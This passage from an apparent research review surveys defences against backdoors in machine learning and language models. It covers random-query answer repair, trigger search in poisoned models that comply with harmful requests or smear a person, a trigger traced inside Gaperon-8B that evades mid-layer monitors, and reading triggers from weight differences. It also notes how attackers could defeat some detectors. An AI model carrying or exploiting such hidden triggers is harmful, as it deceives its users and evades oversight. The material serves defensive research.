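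An attacker can choose which inputs a backdoor corrupts, so the errors are not random. The mitigation methods therefore query the model only at random points, each distributed like an ordinary input, and combine the answers to find the answer at the input of interest. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs can be wrong at only a few of these points. Smoothing, a common defence that averages the model's answers close to the input, lacks this protection because an attacker can corrupt all the nearby inputs. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on planting backdoors describes an earlier method for "immunizing" a model during use, which resembles smoothing and works only if the model's answers change smoothly.

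The new methods need no access to the weights and assume nothing about the model beyond what the client can verify, but they do make assumptions about the true answers. If the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, the client can repair the model's answer to one input at a time. If they are close to a "Fourier-heavy" Boolean function, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few input bits, the client can build an entirely clean model. In each case, the result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

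In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is random. Here the distribution occurs naturally, and the attacker may choose the input. The methods guarantee only an answer that is accurate on average and that the backdoor can't influence, not the exact answer a clean model would give.

None of this yet applies to language models. Nobody knows whether the next word is close to a low-degree polynomial of the prompt, or how to split a prompt into random prompts whose continuations determine the original prompt's continuation. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) takes a related, practical approach, removing unknown backdoors from language models through internal mechanisms that those backdoors share with a known one.

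### Mitigation against detection

A defender who faces a manipulated input can either flag it or answer it correctly. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study how well each option works when attacker and defender both have limited computing power. The model is honestly trained, and the attacker tries to fool it with a batch of inputs. The defender succeeds by answering most of the batch correctly or by flagging it at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

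For classification, they prove that one side always has a winning strategy if it has roughly the square of the other side's resources. For every task that circuits somewhat smaller than √S can learn, at least one of these exists:

- an attack of size O(S) that fools every defender much smaller than √S, without being noticed; or
- a published model of size O(S), with a rule for flagging inputs, that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S.

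For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, this can fail when the gap is slightly smaller. For one constructed task, every published model can be defeated by some attacker within the limit, but a defender who does further work after seeing the inputs can still resist attack. In one version, a defender who trained on roughly K examples needs only about √K more after seeing the inputs, or about 1,000 more if K is 1,000,000. The result relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions, and the tasks are artificial.

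Cleaning a model once and publishing it can therefore be a strictly weaker defence than correcting its answers as questions come in. This supports repairing answers one at a time, although the theorem concerns hostile inputs to an honestly trained model and does not directly cover planted backdoors.

### Searching for triggers in trained models

The theorems so far all cover functions that an attacker may design freely, but most backdoors that researchers study in language models come from training on poisoned examples. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 models this way, starting from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender can recover the triggers. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, adopt a hostile tone, or speak badly of a particular person.

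The defender in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. In a review accompanying the paper, Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know the target behaviour. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, and a search for every such rule would find countless harmless ones.

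Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a suspicious prompt never found a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are other strings that produce the same bad behaviour. A much simpler method did better. It tested the real trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens, adding each to some 150 prompts and ranking all the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

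This tests ranking rather than search, because the researchers put the trigger on the list. For a single-token trigger the difference hardly matters, since a defender can try the whole vocabulary, which takes 7.5 million runs with 50,000 tokens and 150 prompts. Trying every pair of tokens on the same prompts would take 375 billion runs.

Jailbreaks also make the ranking less reliable. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of random tokens had the same effect. In the version of that model trained to comply with harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that almost any token can jailbreak is suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger.

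A backdoor trigger can sometimes be found by measuring how closely a model's refusal behaviour depends on the weights that produce it. A trigger that bypasses refusal weakens this dependence more than most jailbreaks do. According to the review, a vocabulary search using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient methods. Measuring the size of the model's "refusal direction" did not help, because in four of the six models the size was almost the same with and without a backdoor.

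### A trigger traced through an 8-billion-parameter model

When researchers know a trigger, they can study how a trained model recognises it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model with 32 layers. During its original training, its developers planted a harmless backdoor in which three Latin words, nine tokens in total, make the model continue an English text in French. The trigger works on 98.9% of prompts.

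The researchers ran the model on 100 prompts with the trigger, and again with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise. They then copied the values of one component from the first run into the second and measured how far the output moved back towards French. This shows how much each component contributes. They found three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the vector at the last position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
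2. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at that position, and no single component does much to develop it.
3. In the last layer, the feedforward step turns the signal into higher scores for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Simple classifiers applied to each layer's activity recognised ordinary French text in every layer. But in much of the second stage they classified the triggered text as English, even though the signal was present and necessary. A monitor that looked for French in the middle of the network would have missed the signal. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the normal difference between the languages. The evidence for this is weaker, because that difference has no stable direction in most of these layers.

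Corrupting the vector at the last position, in any single layer, removed about 95% of the effect or more. This result is of limited use because the model reads its next-token prediction from the last position, so nearly everything it is about to write passes through there. The same corruption also sometimes produced nonsense. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the attention heads that respond to such triggers with those that handle ordinary language, and concludes that triggers take over existing language circuits. It may therefore be hard to remove a trigger without damaging the model's French.

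Kulumba and colleagues already knew the trigger they were studying, and every measurement in their study compares runs with and without it. They located a mechanism, which is easier than discovering that an unknown one exists. Their findings also come from only one trigger in one model. A second trigger, which switches the model's output to German, gave results too noisy to interpret, probably because the model had seen little German.

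### Reading a trigger from the weights

A defender who also has the original, unpoisoned model can do more. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own this measurement is nearly useless, because any further training of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens, and the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average in a few clean models and looks for the token that stands out most.

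In one test, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models with a few hundred million parameters each. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method also finds a trace of the trigger, not the backdoor's mechanism, since the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values.

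### Why learned triggers may be easier to find

Kaneko shows that poisoned labels cannot install a cryptographically protected backdoor. The attacker does not write the weights directly, so training has to learn from examples the rule that recognises triggers. Poisoning can therefore install only rules that an efficient algorithm can learn, and a rule that depends on a secret key is designed to be impossible to learn this way. The result fits the theorem of Christiano and colleagues that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

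Learned triggers are also imprecise. In Gaperon-8B, four of the five other orders of the three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time. In one of the ToxScreen models, the behaviour was triggered by phrases about Joe Biden, but also by phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. Someone searching for such a trigger may therefore see the behaviour after a near miss, and can then narrow down the trigger. If the trigger is cryptographic, a near miss can reveal no more than any other input.

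Poisoning often leaves other traces. Hughes and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 percentage points after poisoning, while other abilities hardly changed. They also trained models to stay close to the original on clean prompts, which should hide such traces. The backdoor for harmful requests then mostly failed to take hold, but the one for a hostile tone often survived.

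Learned triggers are still not easy to find in general. The backdoor against a particular person has no trigger phrase. Any discussion of that person sets it off, so searching the vocabulary won't reveal it unless the defender already suspects who the target is. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation, not on particular words. Detection can also get worse as models grow. Khilar cites work on detection from weights alone in which accuracy fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. Khilar also cites a method that runs the suspect model, which caught 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.
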